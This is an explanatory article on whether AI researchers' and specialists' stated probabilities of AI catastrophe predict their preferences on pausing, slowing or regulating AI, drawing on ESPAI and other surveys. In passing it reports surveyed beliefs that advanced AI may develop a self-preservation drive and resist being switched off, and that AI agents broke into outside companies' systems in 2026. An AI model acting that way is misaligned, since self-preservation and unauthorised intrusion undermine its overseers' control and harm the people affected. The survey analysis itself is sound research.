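# Do stated probabilities of AI catastrophe predict the policies people prefer? The survey evidence

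## What the surveys compare and how a link between two answers is measured

Researchers, forecasters and the public disagree about how likely advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe and what to do about it. Survey researchers ask people for probabilities, such as the chance that AI wipes out humanity, and ask whether governments and companies should halt AI development, slow it, regulate it or speed it up. One would expect the two answers to be linked, with a person who puts the chance of disaster at 50% wanting a halt and a person who puts it at 1% not wanting one. Finding out whether they are linked, and how closely, requires data on people who answered both questions.

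### Stated probabilities

A stated probability, informally called p(doom), is the number or category that a respondent gives for the chance that AI causes a specified catastrophe. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat it as a subjective probability and note that there is no standard method for calculating it. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, so each figure combines one person's guesses about how soon powerful systems will arrive and how well developers and governments will handle them. The figures they collect from well-known people range from 0% (the investor Marc Andreessen) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes that AI researchers' answers to a single survey question ranged from 0% to 100%. This variation is useful here because stated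 probabilities can predict differences in policy preferences only if they vary between respondents.

Two people can give different probabilities because they disagree or because they answered different questions. Surveys differ, for example, in how they define the outcome. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* instead defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Each definition includes events that the other excludes. An AI-designed plague that killed a billion people, after which civilisation recovered, would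 meet only the institute's definition. A permanent takeover without bloodshed would meet only the definition used by Grace and colleagues. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, the wider term "existential risk" covers extinction, irrecoverable collapse and some lasting dystopias.

The time horizon and the assumed pace of AI progress matter as much. In May and June 2026, the institute's panel of experts gave a median probability of 0.08% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow. If progress is rapid, so that AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, the medians are 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100. The largest median is 125 times the smallest, even though the outcome is the same. When a survey doesn't specify the date and the pace of progress, respondents have to make their own assumptions about both.

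Of the conditions a probability question can set, its assumption about policy most complicates a comparison with policy preferences. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience of a Harvard book talk the extinction question and told them to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes a scenario in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts against the risks. Most questions specify neither. Someone who expects governments to step in could therefore answer 5% to an open question and 40% to the Harvard one, and the 40% is the relevant figure for deciding whether governments should step in. If the survey records only the 5%, that person's support for a pause will seem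 inconsistent with their estimate, even though it is sensible.

Many polls ask how worried people are, which is different from asking how likely they think a catastrophe is. Grace and colleagues note that a respondent may rate a scenario as concerning because it is likely, because it would be especially disastrous, or both. A "very concerned" answer therefore cannot be converted into a probability.

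### Policy preferences

A policy preference is a respondent's answer on what should be done about AI. The main options differ in what they would do to the pace of development:

- A pause is a halt, usually temporary, to the development of the most capable systems.
- A slowdown lets development continue at a lower pace than now.
- A ban forbids some kind of system outright, with no set date for lifting the prohibition.
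- Regulation imposes rules on developers, such as tests before release, and may leave the pace where it is.
- More safety research shifts money and people towards reducing the risks, without restricting anyone.
- Acceleration means faster development than now.

Support for one AI policy is poor evidence of support for a similar one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll of 2,051 American adults, found that most people worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, yet very few want to stop AI completely. They prefer slowing it down to stopping it, partly because they think the United States has to compete with China and partly because they expect medical and scientific breakthroughs. A poll that asked the same population only about a ban would understate support for restricting AI.

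Researchers draw similar distinctions. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 34.7% preferred slower AI progress, while 70% wanted society to give safety research more priority. Even if everyone who preferred slower progress also wanted more safety research, about half of those who wanted more safety research would not want slower progress. For the question about pace, respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. A researcher might support a slowdown on those terms but oppose one that applied only to American companies.

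Some questions combine several options in one scale. Grey and Segerie reproduce one about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The answers range from never building AGI, through building it "eventually, but not soon" and building it soon but not at top speed, to building more powerful systems as fast as possible. Because people who want a ban and people who want to speed up development answer on the same scale, their answers are easier to relate to a probability.

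Other popular questions sound like questions about policy but measure something else. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults think AI is developing "too fast", but a person can think so without wanting the government to act. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that in the same poll, eight in ten say the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, which is a goal with no policy for reaching it. The Harvard audience's near-unanimous agreement that reducing extinction risk "should be a global priority" also includes no policy. Forecasts of policy reveal even less about preferences. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, but this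 does not show whether the expert favours such a restriction.

### Four grades of evidence

Totals are the weakest evidence on the link between two answers. A total is the share of a whole sample that gives a particular answer, such as the percentage who think catastrophe is likely or the percentage who want a pause. Journalists and campaigners often report two totals side by side and leave readers to infer the link.

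A cross-tabulation is better because it shows how the people who gave each answer to one question answered the other. Readers can compare the share who support a pause among people with high estimates with the share among people with low estimates. The table also shows how many people combine a low estimate with support for a pause or slowdown, or a high estimate with opposition to one. Its weakness is that dividing estimates into "high" and "low" hides differences within each group. With a cutoff of 10%, for example, respondents who answered 11% and 95% are counted together.

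Correlations and regressions use individual answers and can draw on the whole scale. A correlation measures how closely two answers move together across respondents, from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. A regression estimates how much each of several answers predicts another while holding the rest fixed. This helps when a third attitude may lie behind both answers. For example, someone who distrusts technology companies may expect them to cause a disaster and want them restrained, but would want them restrained even without expecting a disaster. A regression that includes trust can separate its role from that of the expected disaster, if the survey asked about trust. But a regression cannot show which answer influences the other. Someone who already wants a ban may state a high probability because it supports the case for one.

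Researchers use split-sample experiments to test whether people's risk estimates influence their policy preferences. The researcher shows a randomly chosen part of the sample some text about AI risk, shows the rest something else or nothing, and then asks everyone both questions. Because the groups are random, the researcher can attribute differences between them, beyond sampling error, to the text. Suppose the text raises the average estimate by 10 percentage points and support for a pause by 2. Then a large change in belief has accompanied a small change in policy preference, which comes much closer than any correlation to showing how much one affects the other. However, a text that frightens people about extinction may also change their policy answers by making regulators look competent or companies look reckless.

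### Why totals do not settle the matter

The limits of totals are a piece of arithmetic. Let *a* be the share of a sample that gives a high estimate, *b* the share that supports a pause, and *x* the share that does both. The overlap cannot be larger than either group, so *x* is at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. The people who do at least one of the two make up *a* + *b* - *x* of the sample, and this cannot exceed 1, so *x* is at least *a* + *b* - 1. Nor can it be negative. Hence

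max(0, *a* + *b* - 1) ≤ *x* ≤ min(*a*, *b*).

In a hypothetical survey, half the sample gives a high estimate and 70% support a pause. The people who do both could make up anywhere from 20% to 50% of the sample. If they make up 50%, everyone with a high estimate supports a pause, compared with 40% of those with a low estimate. If they make up 20%, those two rates are swapped. The two totals are therefore consistent with a strong positive link, no link or a strong negative link.

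Real pairs of totals also fail to show how far two answers overlap. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling from 2023 in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction and about 60% supported a six-month pause. If one sample had given both results, the share of people who were both concerned and in favour could have been anywhere from about 3% to 43%. A low figure is hard to believe because of what we expect of people, but the totals don't rule it out.

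### How strong a link is

Suppose a survey does report the cross-tabulation. Of 100 invented respondents, 50 give high estimates and 50 give low ones, and their views on a pause divide as follows.

| | Support a pause | Do not support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High estimate | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Low estimate | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Support is 60% in the first row and 40% in the second, so a newspaper could fairly report that people who fear catastrophe are 50% more likely to want a pause. The correlation in a two-by-two table is the product of the two matching cells minus the product of the two mismatched cells, with the result divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. Here that is (30 × 30 - 20 × 20) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 500 / 2,500 = 0.2.

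Squaring the correlation gives the shared variance, the proportion of the person-to-person variation in one answer that the other accounts for. For a correlation of 0.2, this is 0.04, or 4%. If we code support as 1 and everything else as 0, the variance of support is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the whole sample and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 within each row. Knowing a person's estimate therefore reduces the variance by 0.01, which is 4% of 0.25. Someone who used the estimates to predict each respondent's policy would get 60 out of 100 right, compared with about 50 by tossing a coin.

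So what would it take to say that the probability *tightly* predicts the policy? Keeping both questions evenly split, the possibilities look like this:

| Correlation | Support among high estimates | Support among low estimates | Shared variance | Mismatches per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 40% | 4% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 25% | 25 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 15% | 49% | 15 |
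| 0.9 | 95% | 5% | 81% | 5 |

There is no official threshold, but it seems fair to call two answers "tightly" linked when their correlation is about 0.7 or higher. At that level, the probability estimate accounts for roughly half the variance in policy preferences, and most people's preferences fall on the side their estimate would predict. A correlation of 0.2 is a real but loose link, which can still matter in politics. The Los Angeles Times reports that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. Few would call that gap of some 25 points trivial, even though party is a poor guide to what any particular Democrat thinks.

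Noisy estimates and lopsided policy questions can both make a measured correlation lower than the true one. Even among the self-selected Harvard audience, only 17% were "very" or "completely" confident in their figure before the talk, and wording alone can change such figures. If a respondent would say 5% this week and 20% the next, the number will track any policy view less closely than the underlying worry does. A policy question is lopsided when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Before the talk, 57% of that audience put the risk at 40% or more and 93% agreed with the global-priority statement. Even if everyone who did not agree had given an estimate below 40%, the correlation between those two yes-or-no groupings could not have exceeded about 0.3, because only 7% did not agree.

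Even if surveys measured accurately and people were entirely consistent, stated probabilities would not perfectly predict policy preferences, because people also consider how much a policy would change the risk and what drawbacks it would have. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 30% has good reason to oppose a pause if they think it would hand the lead to a more reckless developer, while someone at 2% could reasonably support a pause that they think would be effective and have few drawbacks.

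## Surveys of AI researchers who publish at leading venues

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asks AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and how fast they would like AI to progress. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the survey four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Grace and colleagues wrote up the 2023 wave, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, covers the 2024 wave. The large recent waves and numerical probabilities should make ESPAI useful for testing how closely the two answers are related, but the headline results are totals across respondents, which can only set limits on how strong that relationship is.

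### How ESPAI asks about risk and pace

For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues looked for the email address of everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They reached about 18,500 working addresses, offered $50 for taking part and got replies from 15%. They gave each person a random selection of the questions to keep the questionnaire short.

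Two of the questions concern catastrophe. The first, which every respondent received, is about the long-run impact of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming such machines will exist, respondents divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%.

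Each respondent also got one of three versions of the question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The general version, which specifies no date or mechanism, drew 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. The means are well above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high figures.

Only about a quarter of the sample, 675 people, got the question about pace. It asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". The answers were 4.8% "much slower", 29.9% "somewhat slower", 26.9% the current speed, 22.8% "somewhat faster" and 15.6% "much faster". In total, 34.7% preferred slower progress and 38.4% faster. Grace and colleagues left out 29 people who answered "other", and the published percentages fit the remaining 646 exactly.

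This question is a rough measure of policy preference, because it mentions no law, government or company and has no option for a pause. Someone who wants a halt has to either choose "much slower", which groups them with people who want a large but partial slowdown, or write in another answer, which leaves them out of the percentages.

### The answers in 2023

On the general extinction question, 47% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. That is about ten times the share who wanted AI progress to be much slower, and about three times as many respondents wanted much faster progress as wanted much slower. However the two answers are related, many researchers who see a considerable risk of extinction evidently don't want progress to be much slower.

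Grace and colleagues compared each respondent's probability for good outcomes with their probability for bad ones. About 68% were net optimists, who thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Among these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Since 58% of the whole sample did so, the figure for everyone else must have been about 78%. General optimism is therefore associated with less fear of extinction, but only loosely. About a third of all respondents were net optimists who also put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

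For someone in that third, the probability of catastrophe is one part of a wider forecast. A researcher who expects a 10% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of rapid human flourishing may answer differently on pace from one who expects the same 10% but only modest benefits. A survey that asked only about extinction would not distinguish between them.

Grace and colleagues also asked 671 respondents how far concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The published figures are again totals, so they don't show how these respondents estimated the risk themselves. But 58% of the full sample put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, so unless the 671 differed sharply from the rest, some researchers must both give an estimate that high and think public alarm is largely confused. Those researchers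 have a reason to be wary of policies that public alarm might produce.

### From 2023 to 2024

AI Impacts collected the answers for the fourth wave in December 2024 and published them 21 months later. The Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu reports that the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses (about 10%). It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The 2024 figures here come second-hand from Portfolio.hu, but for the extinction question, the Czech site smartmania.cz gives the same median and, to the nearest whole number, the same mean in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

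| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General extinction question, median | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| General extinction question, mean | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Gave 10% or more (three wordings combined) | – | about 47% | 51% |
| Prefer slower progress | – | 34.7% | 34% |
| of whom "much slower" | – | 4.8% | 9% |
| Prefer current speed | – | 26.9% | 29% |
| Prefer faster progress | – | 38.4% | 34% |
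| Want more priority for safety research | 68% | 70% | 72% |

Between the first row and the fourth, the median probability of an extinction-level outcome doubled, but the share who preferred slower progress did not grow. This does not necessarily mean that researchers became twice as worried and that the added worry had no effect on what they wanted.

That conclusion relies on the median, which made a small rise in researchers' estimates look like a doubling. In 2023 the median answer was 5%, but 47% of respondents answered 10% or more. Hardly anyone answered in between, so the median would jump to 10% if another three or four respondents in every hundred answered 10% or more. Something like this seems to have happened. With all three question wordings combined, the share answering 10% or more rose by about 4 percentage points, and the mean rose from roughly 16.6% to 18.2%.

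So small a rise would have changed the answers on pace only slightly, even if the two answers were strongly linked. Suppose 85% of people who gave a probability of 10% or more preferred slower progress, compared with 15% of the rest. Moving 4 people in every 100 from the low group to the high group would then add about 3 points to the share preferring slower progress. With a weaker link, at rates of 60% and 40%, it would add less than 1 point. The 2023 pace figure alone has a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way, because so few people got the question. The comparison between waves therefore cannot distinguish a strong link from a weak one, and the lack of change in the share preferring slower progress is only weak evidence that the two answers are unconnected.

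Preferences did shift within the camps. The "much slower" group nearly doubled, from 5% to 9%, which implies that "somewhat slower" fell from 30% to about 25%. Support for faster progress fell by about 4 points, so a small lead for the faster camp became a tie. Higher estimates may have contributed, but so may other changes in the same period. For example, the 2024 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of existing by 2042, five years earlier than the 2023 wave did. Someone who expects such machines sooner may want more time to prepare even if their probability of catastrophe is the same.

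### What the 2024 totals allow

Comparing waves does not settle the matter, but the totals within a single wave show the minimum share of researchers who gave a high estimate without preferring slower progress. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more and 34% preferred slower progress. Even if everyone who preferred slower progress gave 10% or more, another 17% of respondents gave estimates that high and did not prefer slower progress. The three pace answers add up to 97%, and the missing 3% may have answered "other". Even if they all gave 10% or more too, at least 14% of respondents gave estimates that high and chose the current speed or a faster one.

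Therefore, at least a quarter to a third of the high-estimate group do not prefer slower progress. The totals are also consistent with nobody in that group preferring it. The correlation between estimates and preferences could be anywhere from about -0.73 to 0.70. The top of that range only just reaches the level at which it seems fair to call the link tight, and it would require every researcher with an estimate below 10% to reject slower progress.

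These minimums assume that the people who got the pace question resembled the rest of the sample, which random selection makes likely, though with some error. If AI Impacts again put the question to about a quarter of respondents, the 34% could be off by 5 points in either direction, and the minimum of 17 would change too.

The result also depends on using 10% as the dividing line. In 2024, 26% of respondents gave 25% or more, and they could all have been among the 34% who preferred slower progress. Lowering the line raises the minimum number of mismatches. In 2023, 58% gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome and 35% preferred slower progress, so at least 23% of respondents gave 5% or more but did not prefer slower progress.

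ESPAI's totals show that some researchers with high estimates do not want slower progress, but they do not show whether any researchers with low estimates want it. The 49% with estimates below 10% and the 34% who want slower progress add up to less than 100%, so the two groups might not overlap at all, or might overlap almost completely.

### The comparison that the 2023 data would support

A cross-tabulation of the answers on risk and pace would make this guesswork unnecessary, but Grace and colleagues present them separately in their main text. They do compare risk estimates across other characteristics of respondents. For example, seniority made little difference, while people who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes.

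The 2023 data should allow the missing comparison between respondents' probabilities of catastrophe and their views on the pace of AI progress. The question about long-run impact was answered by 2,704 respondents, or 97% of the sample, and 2,637 answered one of the three extinction questions. Nearly everyone who answered the question on pace must therefore have given at least one probability of catastrophe, and most will have given two. Grace and colleagues have put the anonymised answers online. In December 2024 AI Impacts added a reanalysis by Ben Weinstein-Raun, along with its code, which should reduce the work of preparing the data.

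With 646 usable pace answers, an analyst could estimate the correlation to within about 0.08 either way, which is precise enough to distinguish a weak correlation of 0.2 from none or from a strong one. The question on long-run impact would be better for the main test because everyone saw the same wording. The extinction questions could serve as a check, though splitting the 646 people among three wordings would leave only about 320 for the general version.

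Beyond calculating a single correlation, an analyst could check whether preference for slower progress rises steadily with the estimated probability of catastrophe or jumps at some level, such as 10% or 25%. Respondents also gave a probability for extremely good outcomes, so a regression could show whether that probability predicts the pace they prefer better than the probability of catastrophe does. If it does, researchers who want faster progress may differ from those who want slower progress mainly in how likely they think extremely good outcomes are.

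### More safety research, at almost any estimate

The policy-like proposal with the widest support in ESPAI is to give more priority to AI safety research. The share of respondents in favour rose from 70% in 2023 to 72% in 2024.

Many researchers with low estimates must support giving safety research more priority. In 2024, 49% of respondents gave a probability below 10%, and only 28% did not want safety research to have more priority. So at least 21% of respondents gave a probability below 10% and wanted more priority for safety research. This means at least four in ten of those with low estimates wanted more priority for it, and possibly nearly all of them did.

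Earlier surveys also show that support for giving safety research more priority does not depend on a high typical estimate of risk. In ESPAI's 2016 wave, the median respondent gave a 5% probability to an extremely bad long-run outcome, and 49% of respondents wanted safety research to have more priority. In 2023 the median was still 5%, but 70% wanted this. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of such an outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while support rose slightly.

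Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted AI safety to have more priority. The team described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at behaving as their operators intend. In forecasts that an overlapping team collected in 2019, the median researcher gave an extremely bad outcome a 2% chance, the lowest estimate among these surveys. The median in the 2022 wave of ESPAI was higher, at 5%, but about the same share of researchers wanted more priority for safety.

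One reason is that the proposal is broad. ESPAI's examples of safety research include making algorithms easier to interpret, verifying software formally and studying how policy can maximise the public benefits of AI. In 2023 half of the respondents also saw an example about reducing bias in AI models, and their answers were almost the same as those of the other half. A researcher who dismisses the risk of extinction can still support most of this research. Respondents would also give up little under the proposal and might even receive some of the funding, whereas slower progress could hold up their own work.

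Researchers were less keen when Grace and colleagues asked them to rank one safety problem against other AI research. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who described the problem, argues that an advanced AI system gives you exactly what you ask for, which may differ from what you want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Respondents could therefore take a danger seriously without wanting to prioritize it, even when the policy in question was only a choice of research topic.

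### The dispute over the sample and the framing

Critics of ESPAI, including the machine-learning researchers Thomas Dietterich and Tim van Erven, have objected to its sample and the framing of its questions. About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not reply. If researchers who worry about AI are more willing to respond, the published estimates are too high. The framing could also raise the estimates, because asking for the probability of human extinction suggests that extinction is a possibility worth estimating.

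Grace and colleagues reply that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this kind. In an analysis they cite, the median response rate across 199 online surveys was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. This is a fair defence of their diligence, but a normal response rate does little to show that the sample is representative.

Other evidence bears more directly on whether worried researchers were more likely to respond. The invitation described the survey only vaguely, so they could not easily recognise it as a survey about extinction. The team offered everyone the $50 reward after a small test showed that it raised the response rate substantially, which gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to reply. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and only 10.3% of respondents had thought extensively about the social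 impacts of smarter-than-human AI.

That last figure puts a rough limit on one form of bias. If all of those people gave an extinction-level outcome 10% or more, and none of them belonged in the sample, removing them would lower the share at 10% or more on the general question from 47% to about 41%. Committed worriers therefore can't account for most of the high estimates. The limit does not cover people who are mildly worried and have thought about it less, who might still be over-represented.

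Critics also complain that few people answered the extinction questions. The complaint had some merit in 2022, when 149 of 738 respondents answered the general version and 162 answered a second one. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey's methods, Grace points out that everyone who completed the survey answered a question on outcomes similar to extinction in two different ways. In 2023, all four versions produced medians of 5% or 10%, which addresses the worry that the result depends on one choice of words. It does not answer the broader objection about framing, since all four versions mention extinction.

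The surveys might also be biased in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who expect little from AI may have left the field or never joined it. However, researchers can be optimistic about AI's potential and still fear it, because those who expect very powerful systems have more reason to think about what those systems could destroy.

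The 2024 wave had a lower response rate. Portfolio.hu reports that the survey team thinks it probably under-represents researchers at the companies building the most advanced models, because these companies now publish less at the six venues. Those researchers may know the most about current systems, and a slowdown would affect their work directly. The answers also predate AI developments in 2025 and 2026.

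A biased sample may, however, distort the link between estimates and preferences less than it distorts the totals. If worried researchers are twice as likely to reply, whatever pace they prefer, ESPAI overstates how many of them there are but still correctly shows what share of them want slower progress. The link would be distorted if the chance of replying depended on the combination of views. For instance, if researchers who were both worried and in favor of a slowdown were especially eager to take part, the two answers would look more closely connected than they are.

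### Other surveys of researchers

Surveys by other teams mostly measure either the perceived risk of catastrophe or policy preferences, or measure both in ways that are hard to relate to a probability. In 2022 a team surveyed researchers who publish at conferences on computational linguistics, the field behind today's language models. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. The result gained attention as a sign of concern within the field. Only 327 of a target population of 6,323 took part, a smaller proportion than in any recent wave of ESPAI. "Plausible" also has no fixed numerical meaning, so two researchers who both put the chance at 2% could give opposite answers.

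O'Donovan and co-authors asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to describe their worries in their own words. Portfolio.hu reports that just 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with ESPAI, where about half give an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance, because a person can think extinction fairly likely and still name something else first, such as a harm that is already happening. ESPAI's respondents rank their concerns in a similar order. In 2024, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% and 43% for two scenarios in which powerful AI has the wrong goals or causes a catastrophe.

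If so few researchers worry mainly about extinction, other concerns may well shape their views on policy. A researcher might want AI development to slow down because of deepfakes or inequality while giving extinction a probability near zero.

In what appears to be the same survey, four in ten researchers said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% favoured pushing ahead (Tech Brew, 2025). The 40% is close to the share in ESPAI who prefer slower progress, but the statement is weaker. Researchers could agree with it and still want the current speed, or a slightly faster one. The survey also found that 51% thought AI research will inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence, a belief that could make a slowdown seem either futile or urgent.

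A newer survey suggests more support for restraint. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced models. The survey seems to be an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. Opinion may have shifted since ESPAI's last wave, after a year in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems and leading developers paused some of their training. But the poll combines slowing with stopping, covers only the most advanced models, and is small enough that sampling error alone is about 10 percentage points either way. Each of these differences could explain part of the gap between its figure and ESPAI's 34%.

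## Surveys of risk specialists and forecasting panels

Most researchers who answer ESPAI do not specialise in AI risk. Specialists, and members of communities that constantly discuss AI risk, have had more time to settle on a probability and consider what should follow from it. They also tend to give high estimates. If many of them think catastrophe fairly likely but still disagree about a pause, then a high estimate does not determine which policy a person prefers. Surveys of these groups provide much less evidence about people with low estimates, because the groups include few such people. The correlation between estimates and policy preferences will also tend to be weaker within these groups than in a wider population, because their members' estimates differ less.

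### Concern, familiarity and timing among 111 AI experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% replied. He also wrote to around 100 PhD students and 20 contacts on LinkedIn. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship through which he ran the project.

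Field asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements about AI on a five-point scale, and to rate how well they knew several ideas from safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, including self-preservation. Despite the paper's title, Field reports no numerical probability of catastrophe.

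The nearest substitutes for a stated probability are two statements about concern. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone rated both statements, at least 20% of the sample agreed with both. Someone who thinks the true risk is 5% and keeps hearing 50% could reasonably do so, so neither statement can stand in for a probability.

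The main policy item is the scale that Grey and Segerie reproduce, which runs from never building AGI to building it as fast as possible. Field defines AGI here as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. On a second item, less directly about policy, only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Neither item mentions a pause, a law or a treaty.

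Field found that the answers formed two clusters. In one, which he calls "AI as controllable tool", people who thought the risks were overstated also tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that we can always switch them off. They tended to want AGI sooner and to know less about safety research. In the other, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people who believed that advanced systems will develop a drive for self-preservation tended to worry about catastrophe, know more about safety research and prefer caution. Because the clusters group beliefs rather than people, one person can hold some beliefs from each.

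Field gives only partial figures for how closely the beliefs within a cluster are correlated. He describes the correlation between preferred timing and views on the seriousness of AI risk as one of the strongest in his data, but gives no coefficient for it in the text. His network diagram connects any two answers with a correlation of at least 0.25, which is only about 6% shared variance. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was -0.23, or about 5% shared variance. He describes the general link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong, so he evidently uses the word for correlations far below 0.7.

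People who would build AGI "soon" averaged 3.4 out of 5 on the statement that we can always turn off badly behaved AIs, while those who would never build it averaged 1.8. That gap is larger than the standard deviation of the whole sample's answers. However, the statement is about whether people could control AI, which is only one factor in how likely a catastrophe is.

A handful of safety researchers may account for much of the correlation across the sample. The average scores that Field reports for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. They averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics. A gap that wide would by itself produce a correlation of roughly 0.35 to 0.4 between being a safety researcher and rejecting the statement. Safety researchers also knew more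 of the safety concepts and mostly wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon".

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. This fits his explanation, but it would also fit if people who were already worried were more likely to read the safety literature. Either way, he found that concern, familiarity and preferred timing are related, but his data cannot show whether a person's numerical estimate of the risk is related to them too.

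### Support for a pause among people who work on AI safety

A survey of alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, included a more direct question about policy. In early 2024 the company AE Studio recruited about 125 of these researchers through posts on the discussion site LessWrong, the hub of the "rationalist" community, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that more than 60% agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development".

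That is strong support, though well short of unanimity in a group that works to prevent AI from going wrong. AE Studio reports no probabilities of catastrophe, so we can't tell whether those who did not agree had lower estimates or doubted that a pause would help. The statement also combines two policies, a dramatic slowdown and a halt. When a reader raised this, Berg, one of the survey's authors, replied that the aim was to find out whether researchers thought the current pace of progress acceptable, and that the "or" made no difference to that. The wording matters here because a researcher who wants a dramatic slowdown but opposes a halt gives the same answer as one who wants everything stopped.

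AE Studio tested what predicts support for a pause, using respondents' scores for personality, moral values and other traits. It trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, and found that the most useful score was how much a person values liberty, which includes resistance to government control. Berg concludes that liberty "generally mediates" willingness to support a pause. This goes further than the analysis allows, because the ranking shows which of the included scores helped the model most, but not the size or direction of liberty's effect. The model also did not include respondents' probabilities of catastrophe, which might have been more useful than liberty. Still, differences in how much people value liberty could plausibly explain why two equally frightened people disagree about a pause, since a government would probably have to enforce it.

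Support for slower progress also had little bearing on what these researchers thought acceptable in their own work. They generally disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might make AI more capable. AE Studio speculates that they think AI is already progressing so fast that their own work would add little.

Some specialists oppose a pause on strategic grounds. In the interviews summarised in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), two of the common answers about the safety movement's mistakes were that it had advocated an unhelpful pause and that it had historically ignored policy as a route to safety. These answers are compatible, since someone can want more regulation of AI and still think a pause is the wrong demand. The interviews show that some specialists hold this view, but not what share of them do.

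A survey from February 2026 comes closer to asking for both a probability and a priority. Fifty-nine people at a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, and nobody gave less than 5%. They also rated whether their community should direct more or less effort towards several risks. They leaned slightly towards less effort on the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

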